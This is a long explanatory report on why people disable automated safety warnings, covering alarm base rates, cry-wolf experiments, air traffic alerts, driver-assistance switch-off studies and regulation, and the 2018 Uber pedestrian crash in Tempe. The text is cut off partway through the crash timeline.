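# Why users switch off automated safety assistance, and what it means for the design of AI oversight

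## How a working safeguard comes to be switched off

An automated safeguard is any device or program that warns a person of a hazard, steps in to prevent harm, or holds up an action until someone approves it. Examples include smoke detectors, lane-departure alerts in cars, drug alerts on a doctor's screen, and the approval prompts that appear before an AI coding agent (a program that writes and runs software for its user) acts. People often disable or bypass such safeguards, including ones that work as designed. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have investigated why for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. This matters for AI because many AI safety measures depend on a person who reads the warnings and can refuse to approve an action.

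On 20 April 2010, gas from a blown-out well ignited on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, and eleven people died. According to the investigation by the U.S. Coast Guard (2011), the chief electronics technician testified that the crew routinely set some of the rig's gas detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake people who were asleep. A detector in that mode still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. The crew had also bypassed a system meant to cut electrical power when safety features of the ventilation failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran the same way.

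How much the silenced detectors contributed is disputed. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reported that the technician, who was suing the rig's owner, said he had complained about the detectors repeatedly. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* replied that an inhibited alarm still sounded for the people on watch on the bridge. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge that night, but nobody there shut down the engines. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedures on when to do so.

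So the crew had switched one safeguard off and inhibited another, configuring it so that some of its alerts never appeared. A person can also leave a safeguard running but override a particular alert, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug despite a warning. When the safeguard is a request for permission, a person can also defeat it by approving without reading. An investigator can usually find an override in a log, but an inhibited alert may leave no record, and an unread approval leaves the same record as a careful one.

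### Disuse, misuse and trust

The standard terms for how people deal with automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, in which a person trusts automation where it is unreliable and so fails to monitor it. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who still have to work around it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so the person who switches off a safeguard may not be the only one at fault.

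In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that research had found both misuse and disuse of automation to be frequent among operators. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that whether a person tends toward misuse or disuse depends in large part on trust. Few operators fully understand the automation they work with, especially when something unforeseen happens, and trust guides their reliance when their understanding is incomplete.

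On this account, the aim is calibration, a match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is in the situation, so more trust is not always better. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their automated navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators had too little trust in automated controllers and rejected ones that could have helped them. Lee and See also consider whether people distinguish between more and less reliable parts of a system, which they call specific trust. For example, a person with specific trust knows that the smoke detector by the kitchen goes off for toast while the one in the hall does not. Without that distinction, they might take the batteries out of both because of the kitchen detector's false alarms.

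### Thresholds and base rates

Calibrated trust in an alert depends on how often the alert is right, and that number is usually lower than the quality of the detector would suggest. A detector typically computes some score, such as a gas concentration or a time to collision, and gives an alert when the score crosses a threshold. If the danger is real and the alert sounds, that is a hit; if the danger is real and nothing sounds, a miss. An alert with no danger present is a false alarm. (Silence when all is well, the commonest outcome by far, has the name correct rejection.)

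Two rates describe the detector. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of dangers that set it off, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe cases that do. The user experiences neither of these directly. What the user learns from living with a safeguard is its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real hazard, and precision also depends on the base rate *p*, the share of all cases that are dangerous:

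precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If a safeguard makes 10,000 checks, 10 of them dangerous, and it detects 95% of dangers but gives a false alarm on 2% of safe checks, it will produce about 9.5 true alerts and 200 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 4.5%, so a user who has answered twenty alerts has probably met at most one real danger. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise precision to about 32%, whereas detecting all 10 dangers with the false-alarm rate still at 2% would raise it only to about 4.8%.

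The base rate also explains how a safeguard can pass its tests and then perform poorly in use. On a test set in which half the cases are dangerous, the original detector's precision is 98%. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the disuse they described to designers neglecting the base rate when they trade false alarms against omissions. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that precision is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

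A designer who hears complaints about false alarms can raise the threshold, but this also reduces hits. The figures below show the trade-off for the same 10,000 checks. They assume that the scores of safe and dangerous checks follow two bell curves of equal width, the usual simplification in signal detection theory (the mathematics of telling a signal from noise).

| Setting | Dangers caught, of 10 | Dangers missed | False alerts | Precision |
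|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 850 | 1.2% |
| Original threshold | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 200 | 4.5% |
| Threshold raised | 7.9 | 2.1 | about 20 | 28% |
| Better detector | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 20 | 32% |

Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Cutting false alarms tenfold without missing more real hazards requires a detector that better distinguishes hazards from harmless situations, using a better sensor or more information.

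A careful designer may still choose a low threshold. Suppose a missed danger is a thousand times as bad as a needless alert. On the same curves, the setting that minimizes expected harm catches about 97% of dangers but produces some 320 false alerts, so only about 3% of alerts are real. A rational designer would therefore choose a setting that produces more false alerts than the original. But this calculation assumes that somebody acts on every alert.

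### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

People who have heard many false alarms are suspected of answering later ones slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none. In an account of the same experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) reported that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

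Matching would invalidate the designer's calculation. If users answered 4.5% of the alerts at the original threshold in the table, they would act on fewer than one of the 10 dangers. At the raised threshold, they would answer 28% and act on about two, even though the safeguard itself misses more. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume the students' habit would hold at a reliability well below the lowest that Bliss tested, but they show how a less sensitive safeguard could protect people better.

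Slower response is a less obvious harm than silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. The gauge went out of range in 40 of each student's 80 scored trials. One group had no help, and a second had a perfect spoken alert. A third had an alert that caught all 40 events but added 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an alert that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 events.

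With the perfect aid, students answered a true alarm in 0.41 seconds. With the aid prone to false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they checked the gauge before agreeing. The aid prone to misses did not slow students down, and they answered the few alarms it gave in 0.37 seconds.

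False alarms in the experiment damaged both compliance, which is what people do when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is what they do while the system is silent. The students whose aid gave false alarms also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. One would expect misses to damage reliance in this way, and false alarms to damage only compliance. The groups were small and later work did not find the effect on reliance, so the finding about slow response is firmer.

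That later work is the most informative on when false alarms matter. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies by mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers of bad product. The detector always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the base rate of bad containers, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%.

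In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. They ended up answering only about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and nearly all of them when it was 70% or higher. Responses varied among the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

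For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues added a button that let people inspect the container, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at 10% precision, where nine checks in ten only confirmed that the alarm was false, people kept checking most alarms, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. The checking reduced the number of supply orders they filled, to an average of about 61 in the conditions with precision of 50% or less, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment changed surprisingly little. The effect did return when people had to perform another task at the same time. They then ignored most alarms at 10% precision, although they still mainly checked them at 30%.

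### Why air traffic controllers did not stop listening

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the same effect among working controllers, who have more at stake than students in a simulation. They collected radar tracks and alert data for 495 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close. They sorted the true alerts from the false and checked whether and when the controller changed an aircraft's path. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, which suggests that the false alerts had not led to neglect. Those centres did have more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered ones were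 true. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and 497 alerts and reached the same conclusion.

These alerts were no more accurate than the ones in the laboratory. Since 45% of them were false, their precision was about 55%, and the aid that so badly slowed the students in the study by Dixon and colleagues had a precision of 56%.

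The radar screen is a more plausible explanation. Controllers already watch the traffic that the alert describes, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often issued a course change before the alert came. Like the people with the inspection button, they could check for themselves, and checking was already their job. The students with the joystick could check too, but only by reading an awkward gauge while their target drifted away. The field data offer some support for this explanation, because controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less when a conflict was harder to visualise. Training and responsibility for lives probably matter as well, though the comparison doesn't isolate their effects.

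The finding covers only centres where 58% or fewer of the alerts were false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over eleven months were false. It is hard to believe that controllers there found those alerts informative.

Alert statistics also depend on what counts as a bad alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres, and 91% of warnings about minimum safe altitude, were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. By this measure, a correct alert can still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem. A related analysis, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts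 in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. Given the radar tracks, it seems more likely that controllers were acting before the alerts sounded than that they were disregarding the system en masse. Any override rate is open to the same doubt unless someone has judged which alerts needed a response.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. When fewer than half of the alarms were correct and participants had no way to check them, they scored best by ignoring every alarm, which also freed time for the other task. Manzey and colleagues call this kind of disuse a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety".

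Answering an alert is worthwhile when its precision, multiplied by the harm that answering would prevent, exceeds the burden of answering. At 4.5% precision, a person answers about 22 alerts for each real danger, so the harm prevented must outweigh the effort of all 22 answers. Preventing a gas explosion easily justifies 22 walks to look at the detector, but catching a trivial fault may not justify answering 22 reminders. The result also depends on who is weighing the harm against the effort, because the person who loses a minute to each alert is often not the person a missed danger would hurt.

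Inhibiting a detector, so that it reports to the bridge without sounding the general alarm, can also be sensible because somebody can check the signal there. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* gives the examples of welding shops, where there is always smoke, and cabins, where shower steam may set off a smoke sensor. The practice goes wrong when the person who receives the signal has no instructions, or when someone applies a setting chosen for one room to places where the hazard is real.

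### Four explanations

Low precision is the explanation that laboratory work supports best. It predicts that people will return to an alert if its precision improves and nothing else changes. Getty and colleagues saw something close to this. According to Manzey and colleagues' account of that experiment, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow at 25%.

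But an alert can be right every time and still be a burden to obey. A guard that stops a machine whenever a hand comes near is accurate, but it also slows a worker who has a quota to meet. If this burden leads people to defeat a safeguard, then making the safe action easier should increase use of the safeguard even if its precision stays the same. In the chemical-plant experiments, the burden seemed to come mainly from competing work, and the extra seconds per check mattered little.

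Some people switch off a safeguard because they do not share its goal. A driver who means to exceed the speed limit learns nothing from a speed warning, and a more accurate warning would only interrupt the driver more reliably. Better detection could even make these users more likely to switch the safeguard off. Designers who respond to high rates of disuse by improving the sensor are assuming that users share the safeguard's goal.

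The last possibility is overconfidence. A person may agree with the safeguard's purpose and accept that it is accurate, yet believe that only other people need it. Experience tends to reinforce this belief, because at 4.5% precision, nothing happens more than 95 times in 100 when someone ignores an alert. But confidence can be justified, as it was for the air traffic controllers who acted before the alert. To show that someone is overconfident, an investigator has to compare the dangers the person catches unaided with those the safeguard catches in the same cases.

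## Lane-keeping and speed warnings in cars

Researchers can use cars to test these explanations on ordinary people. Carmakers have sold lane-keeping systems with beeps, vibrations and automatic steering, and with off switches ranging from a single button to a setting several steps into a menu. Researchers can also read a parked car's settings instead of relying on the driver's memory.

A lane-departure warning system uses a camera to find the painted lines on each side of the car. If the car is about to cross a line and the driver has not signalled, the system beeps, shakes the steering wheel or seat, or lights a symbol on the dashboard. Lane-departure prevention, which Europeans usually call lane-keeping assist, also steers slightly, or brakes the wheels on one side, to turn the car back into its lane.

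Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the speed limit, which it finds by reading road signs with a camera, looking up the car's GPS position in a database, or both. Some versions only flash the limit on the dashboard when the driver exceeds it. Others add a sound, and the strongest hold the speed down.

### Why so many of the alerts are needless

A camera can detect a line but not whether the driver means to cross it. Designers therefore treat the turn signal as the sign of intention, but many drivers change lanes without signalling. Each of those lane changes sets off a nuisance alarm, an alert that is technically correct but useless. So does crossing the centre line to get past a parked car. At roadworks, temporary lines may run across the old ones, and the camera can follow the wrong pair.

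Speed assistance also makes errors. The camera may pick up a sign for a parallel road, an unofficial sign or a digital one, according to *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, a press release from the British consumer organisation Which?. A database may also lack the temporary limit at roadworks. One owner complained that her car showed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone, which would prevent a warning where she might need one. A car expert at Which? received a false alert for driving 50 mph over the limit.

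Even a perfect lane camera would give mostly needless alerts, because drivers stray over lines far more often than they crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, describes an early study of Hondas brought in for servicing in *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). Only a third of the cars had the lane-departure warning on, while all but one had the forward-collision warning on. Forward-collision warnings sound much less often in normal driving, which fits the explanation that drivers switch off warnings that are often needless. A general dislike of warnings can't explain the gap, since the owners were the same. Part of the gap might still come from the controls. In the next set of cars that IIHS examined, most lane systems had a one-press off button and front crash prevention did not.

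### What observers found at dealerships

In 2016, observers recorded the settings of 983 vehicles from nine makers at dealership service centres around Washington, DC. Lane systems were on in 51% of them, compared with 90% or more for other crash-avoidance features.

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the study in the same area between August and October 2023. They found lane systems on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles from six makers, and automatic emergency braking on in 93% of 293 vehicles. Visual speed warnings were on in 70% of the 1,214 vehicles that had them, but only 14% of the 763 that could also sound an alert had the sound on.

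Both studies covered only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, because a system that turns itself back on would have been on at the dealership whatever the driver thought of it. This is also why the emergency-braking sample is so small. Most newer cars from these makers either turn emergency braking back on at every start or don't let the driver turn it off.

The results for lane systems varied a great deal by maker:

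| Maker | Vehicles | Lane system on | Main form of warning, besides a visual one | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | button or menu |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | vibration | button or menu |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | vibration | button |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | vibration, then sound | button or menu |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | sound | button |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | sound | button |

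Mazda and Volvo, the two makers with the highest use, make up 60% of the sample, largely because the observers spent longer at their dealerships. Across the other four makers, lane systems were on in about 73% of vehicles, so the jump from 51% to 87% overstates the change. But Cox and colleagues also compared the four makers that appeared in both studies, and that comparison shows a real change. Use rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo. At Mazda it was already 100%, although the earlier study had only two Mazdas with lane-departure prevention.

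The drivers were also mostly urban, with more education and higher incomes than the average American, and the observers saw each car only once. Some Mazdas have a button that turns the lane system off for a single trip, and then the menu setting returns. An owner who pressed it on every trip would still appear in the data as a user. But leaving out all 254 of those cars lowers the overall figure only to 85%.

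### Harder to switch off, or less annoying?

Between the two studies, prevention spread from 44% of the vehicles to 99%. Menus replaced buttons in about half of them, whereas in 2016 only the Volvo XC90 had used a menu. Most makers in the 2023 study had also moved from beeps to vibration. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox credits designs that annoy drivers much less and take slightly more effort to switch off. It would be useful to know how much each part contributed, because making the off switch harder to find does not improve the alerts.

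The case for friction, or making a system harder to switch off, starts with the Volvo XC90, whose lane system was on in 86% of the cars observed in 2016, far above the average. In 2023, Cox and colleagues found that systems with menu controls were 15% more likely to be on than systems with a button, after adjusting for maker, the age of the car and other factors. That estimate rests on fewer cars than it seems to, because Ford, Hyundai and Kia mainly used buttons, so only Honda, Mazda and Volvo allow a comparison of menus with buttons within a brand. At Mazda the type of control made almost no difference. Among 452 Mazdas in which one press of a button turned the system off and kept it off, only 1% had it off.

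Prevention appears to matter more, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Vehicles with prevention were 54% more likely to have their lane system on than vehicles with only a warning, but the warning-only group had just 22 vehicles. All 12 Mazdas in that group had the system on, compared with only 1 of the 10 Hyundais. The 2016 study had many more warning-only cars and found a 35% advantage for prevention, which is probably the better estimate.

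As a rough calculation, if menus raise use by 15%, extending them to half the cars would lift average use from 51% to about 55%. If prevention raises use by 35%, its spread from 44% of cars to nearly all would lift the average to about 60%. Both changes together would give roughly 64%, still below the 73% at the four makers other than Mazda and Volvo. The calculation treats associations as causes and ignores the different mix of makers in 2016, so it indicates only the relative size of the effects. On these numbers, though, menus raised use less than prevention did, and something else also raised it.

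Drivers may be more likely to leave a lane warning on if they feel it as a vibration than if they hear it. In 2016, warnings that drivers could feel were on in 54% of cars and warnings they could hear in 46%. Hyundai and Kia, the two makers that still relied on sound in 2023, had the lowest use. *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert And Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence. It collected data remotely from three General Motors models, the Chevrolet Equinox and two Cadillacs, while owners drove as usual and could turn the systems off. According to the summary by Cox and colleagues, drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by 9 to 1. The car that offered this choice also had its lane warning on twice as much as a car that could only beep. The 9-to-1 preference is more convincing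 because those drivers were choosing within the same car, while people who buy different models may differ in other ways.

If the same camera triggers a vibrating seat and a beep, the share of needless alerts is the same, yet many more people keep the vibration. Low precision therefore can't be the whole reason that drivers switched off the beeping versions. It also matters how much each needless alert bothers the driver, and a buzz in the seat is less bothersome than a noise that everyone in the car can hear.

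Accuracy still has some effect on whether drivers accept and use these systems. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers were more willing to leave a system on all the time if it detected lane lines consistently. In a simulator study, drivers found a lane warning more agreeable when it gave fewer false alarms. The prevention systems with higher use in 2016 also steered sooner and kept the car in its lane more often than those with lower use.

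That last finding seems to conflict with a comment from Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses risk for insurance companies. Smy, in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, quotes him as saying that a car set up to intervene sooner is more insurable but also more annoying to drive. Both could be right. A system that begins to steer early can steer gently, so the driver may hardly notice, but it also intervenes in more situations that would have come to nothing. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how well the system can tell those situations from real danger.

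### Speed warnings people can see and speed warnings they can hear

Drivers preferred the more forceful version of lane systems, but with speed assistance they seemed to prefer the milder one, since most kept the flashing sign and few had the sound on. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS* (2021) lists the safety benefit of warning-only speed assistance as uncertain, and rates versions that assist or restrict the driver higher. Cox and colleagues add that drivers can easily overlook a visual warning, while sounds do reduce speeding. They cite an estimate that widespread audible warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. Drivers are therefore keeping the type of warning that probably does less for safety.

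Many of the 86% of drivers whose warning sound was off may never have turned it on, so we can't conclude that they all rejected it. According to the manual for the 2017 Mazda CX-5, the factory setting displays the speed limit but leaves the warning off. Mazdas made up 164 of the vehicles that could sound an alert, and 77% of them had this setting. Only 2% had the sound on, compared with 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias that could sound an alert. Nineteen cars is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the manufacturer's choice of setting matters at least as much as the driver's opinion of speed warnings.

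Whether drivers accept an alert also depends on the speed at which it sounds. In a survey that Cox and colleagues describe, 80% of drivers would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Drivers who had the sound on in 2023 were more likely to have set it to start at 10 mph over or more. An alert at 1 mph over the limit is correct, so a better sensor would not remove drivers' objection to it.

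A speed warning can still be useful with a higher threshold. In a trial by the American road-safety regulator, drivers who heard an alert at 8 mph over the limit spent less time above that speed, and less time more than 20 mph over the limit. Cox and colleagues prefer a threshold set as a percentage. An alert at 11% over the limit would allow about 8 mph of leeway on many American motorways but only about 3 mph on a 25 mph street. A pedestrian's chance of surviving a collision there depends heavily on the car's speed.

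Some of the variation comes from the drivers. Cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on, after adjusting for maker and the driver's age and gender. Some drivers seem to leave safety systems on while others turn off several, whatever the merits of each.

### What drivers report

Disuse looks much more common in surveys than it did at the dealerships. Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025. At least some of the time, 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance features, and 34% said they turned off emergency braking. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 500 truck drivers surveyed, 56% turned off lane-keeping but only 5% turned off emergency braking.

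The largest of these surveys is in *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), produced by the German engineering firm MdynamiX with Kempten University for the FIA, the international motoring federation. The survey drew 13,374 responses, mostly from Germany and Austria. About 31% said they actively switched lane-keeping off, and about 30% said they did not use it. Only 13% said they switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

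| Who | How measured | Lane system off | Speed assistance off | Emergency braking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK car owners, 2025 | survey, at least sometimes | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| German truck drivers, 2026 | survey | 56% | 16% | 5% |
| European motorists, 2025 | survey | 31% | – | – |
| Vehicles near Washington, DC, 2023 | observed at one moment | 13% | 16% | 7% |

Much of the gap comes from what each study measured. A driver who turns lane-keeping off for one narrow road and then on again counts towards the 42% in the Which? survey, but a dealership observer would almost certainly find the system on. If the drivers in that 42% had it off about a third of the time, an observer would find it off in about 13% of cars, which is the American figure. The two results could therefore describe the same behaviour.

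The European survey and the Washington dealership studies probably don't contradict each other, because the roads and the cars differ. The consumer group Which? notes that lane-keeping can go wrong on narrow roads and can fail to allow for cyclists and parked cars. The cars observed in Washington came from a mostly urban area, where lanes are likely to be wider. European respondents may also have cars that turn the systems back on at every start, so they have to decide on each trip whether to switch them off. The dealership studies excluded such cars.

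Drivers may also be unsure which feature they turned off. MdynamiX cites a study in which 30% of drivers reported knowing little or nothing about the assistance systems in their own cars, and many confused the names. The 34% figure for emergency braking is therefore uncertain. Drivers who disabled a collision beep, or cruise control that kept braking, might well say they had turned off emergency braking.

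The reasons people gave are more informative than the rates. Half of those who turned off lane-keeping in the Which? survey found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Most of those who turned off speed assistance said they didn't need it. Engineers can address the first complaint because it is about how the system behaves. The second might reflect overconfidence or a wish to drive faster than the limit, which a better camera wouldn't change. Among the truck drivers, 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions annoying or distracting. Smy reports that 69% of drivers in Australia who had turned something off gave annoyance or distraction as the reason, although 59% agreed that the systems improve road safety.

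*Assistenzsysteme im Auto*, an article in the German car magazine AUTO BILD, covers another study, in which only 35% of drivers were "very satisfied" with their driving aids. In its headline, the magazine blames false alarms for poor acceptance. The 35% figure measures satisfaction, so it can't be compared with the switch-off rates.

Some organisations blame disuse on poor training. A third of the German truck drivers had received no briefing on their systems, and 45% had relied on informal instructions from colleagues. Danish drivers, whom MdynamiX describes as better informed, were more satisfied with lane-keeping and switched it off less, but Denmark's good roads and different mix of cars may also explain this. The American data give some reason to doubt that poor training explains disuse. People who buy used cars get less explanation from the seller, yet Cox and colleagues found that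 they left lane systems on at least as often as people who bought new. However, the used-car buyers may not have known how to turn the systems off.

### Two answers from regulators

According to FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026), all newly registered vehicles in the European Union have had to have intelligent speed assistance and emergency lane keeping since July 2024. Drivers may switch either system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. For speed assistance, the rules allow a visual warning to come first, with a sound following only if the driver does not slow down.

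A default-on rule requires drivers who don't want the system to switch it off every time they start the car. Under the older American arrangement, an annoyed driver turned the system off once and left it off. A European driver who makes three trips a day would have to do so about a thousand times a year. Drivers who are mildly irritated will probably give up and leave the system on, but those who find it dangerous on local roads will keep switching it off and resenting it. The rule is still far less strict than the 1974 interlock, which kept American cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

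How well it works is uncertain. Which? found high switch-off rates in a country that has not adopted the EU rules, though most cars there use software designed for both markets. The figures at least suggest that many drivers will keep switching off a system if they dislike it enough.

Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, runs a voluntary rating scheme that carmakers care about. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires any function that has to be default-on to start every journey switched on, and a single momentary push of a button must not turn it off. A journey ends when the driver switches the car off and opens the door, so these functions are on again after a stop for fuel.

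Euro NCAP requires only some of these functions to be on by default. Emergency lane keeping must be, and it acts only when the car is about to cross a solid line, leave the road or drift towards oncoming or overtaking traffic. The definition of ordinary lane-keeping assist, which also reacts to other lane markings, doesn't include a default-on requirement. The function that is hardest to switch off therefore has the fewest occasions to annoy drivers. For speed, the displayed limit and a visual warning must be on by default, but drivers must be able to turn the function that controls the car's speed on or off at any time "with a simple operation".

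The protocol also tests accuracy. Testers drive each car for at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, partly at night, and record how often it displays the right speed limit. To earn points for distance, the display must be right for more than 80% of the route. This is a modest standard, since a car could show the wrong limit for nearly 400 km of a 2,000 km route and still pass. At least 60% of the driving in each country is on motorways, where limits seldom change, and no more than 10% is in towns. A second score covers the moments when the limit changes, which should expose some of the errors that a long motorway stretch would hide. Together the two scores are worth 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance.

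Ratings now also cover steering quality. MdynamiX reports that Euro NCAP's 2024 assisted-driving tests gave the highest scores to early, smooth steering interventions and deducted points for abrupt or late ones. Which? expected the 2026 tests to take driver-friendliness into account. Meanwhile, makers have been adjusting their cars. Leapmotor, a Chinese brand, recalibrated the assistance in its first Australian model after complaints that it was too sensitive. *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026) calls driver assistance critical but flawed and reports that Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery promises to improve it, which suggests that Euro NCAP does not regard the problem as solved.

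### Fewer crashes, but not many fewer

Lane systems address crashes that are often severe. IIHS estimates that the systems could be relevant to as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. The measured effect of these systems has been small. Cox and colleagues report that cars with lane-departure warning had 3% to 11% fewer lane-departure crashes, and that estimates for lane-departure prevention are slightly better. MdynamiX describes an American study in which cars with lane-keeping assist were 9% less likely to run off the road, with no significant effect on head-on crashes or sideswipes. In the same study, cars with automatic emergency braking were 43% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead.

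Drivers switching the system off could explain part of this shortfall. Researchers usually compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, and they rarely know whether it was on. If lane-keeping was on in only half of the equipped cars, a 9% reduction across all of them would mean about an 18% reduction where it was on. Raising use to 87% would then increase the overall reduction to roughly 15%. This assumes that drivers who switched it off are as likely to drift out of their lane by accident as other drivers, but they might be more or less attentive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, expects higher use to reduce crashes further, but the dealership study recorded only whether systems were on, not crashes.

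Lane-keeping would still have other limits even if every driver left it on. MdynamiX expects it to improve safety most on country roads and in bad weather, but found that it performs worst in those conditions. According to IIHS, incapacitation plays a role in about a third of lane-drift crashes, often because the driver has fallen asleep or become ill. A warning may not help such a driver. Automatic steering can return the car to its lane, but somebody still has to take over.

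## Automatic emergency braking and the 2018 Tempe crash

Most drivers leave automatic emergency braking on. Observers near Washington found it on in 93% of the cars they checked. The system uses radar, a camera or both to track what is ahead and estimate how soon the car will hit it. If the driver doesn't react to a warning, it applies the brakes. On most journeys it does nothing, so few drivers have a reason to turn it off. But in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company testing the car had disabled the system and was relying on an employee in the driver's seat instead.

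The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

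### The last six seconds

Uber's system found objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle, that goal was usually to continue along its lane.

This method had two weaknesses. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. It also assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated that object as standing still. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept reclassifying her and so kept losing track of her movement.

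| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | – | – | operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | next lane and stationary, alternating | |
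| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | car recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes |
| about 1 | – | – | – | operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path | alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
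| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | operator turns the wheel |

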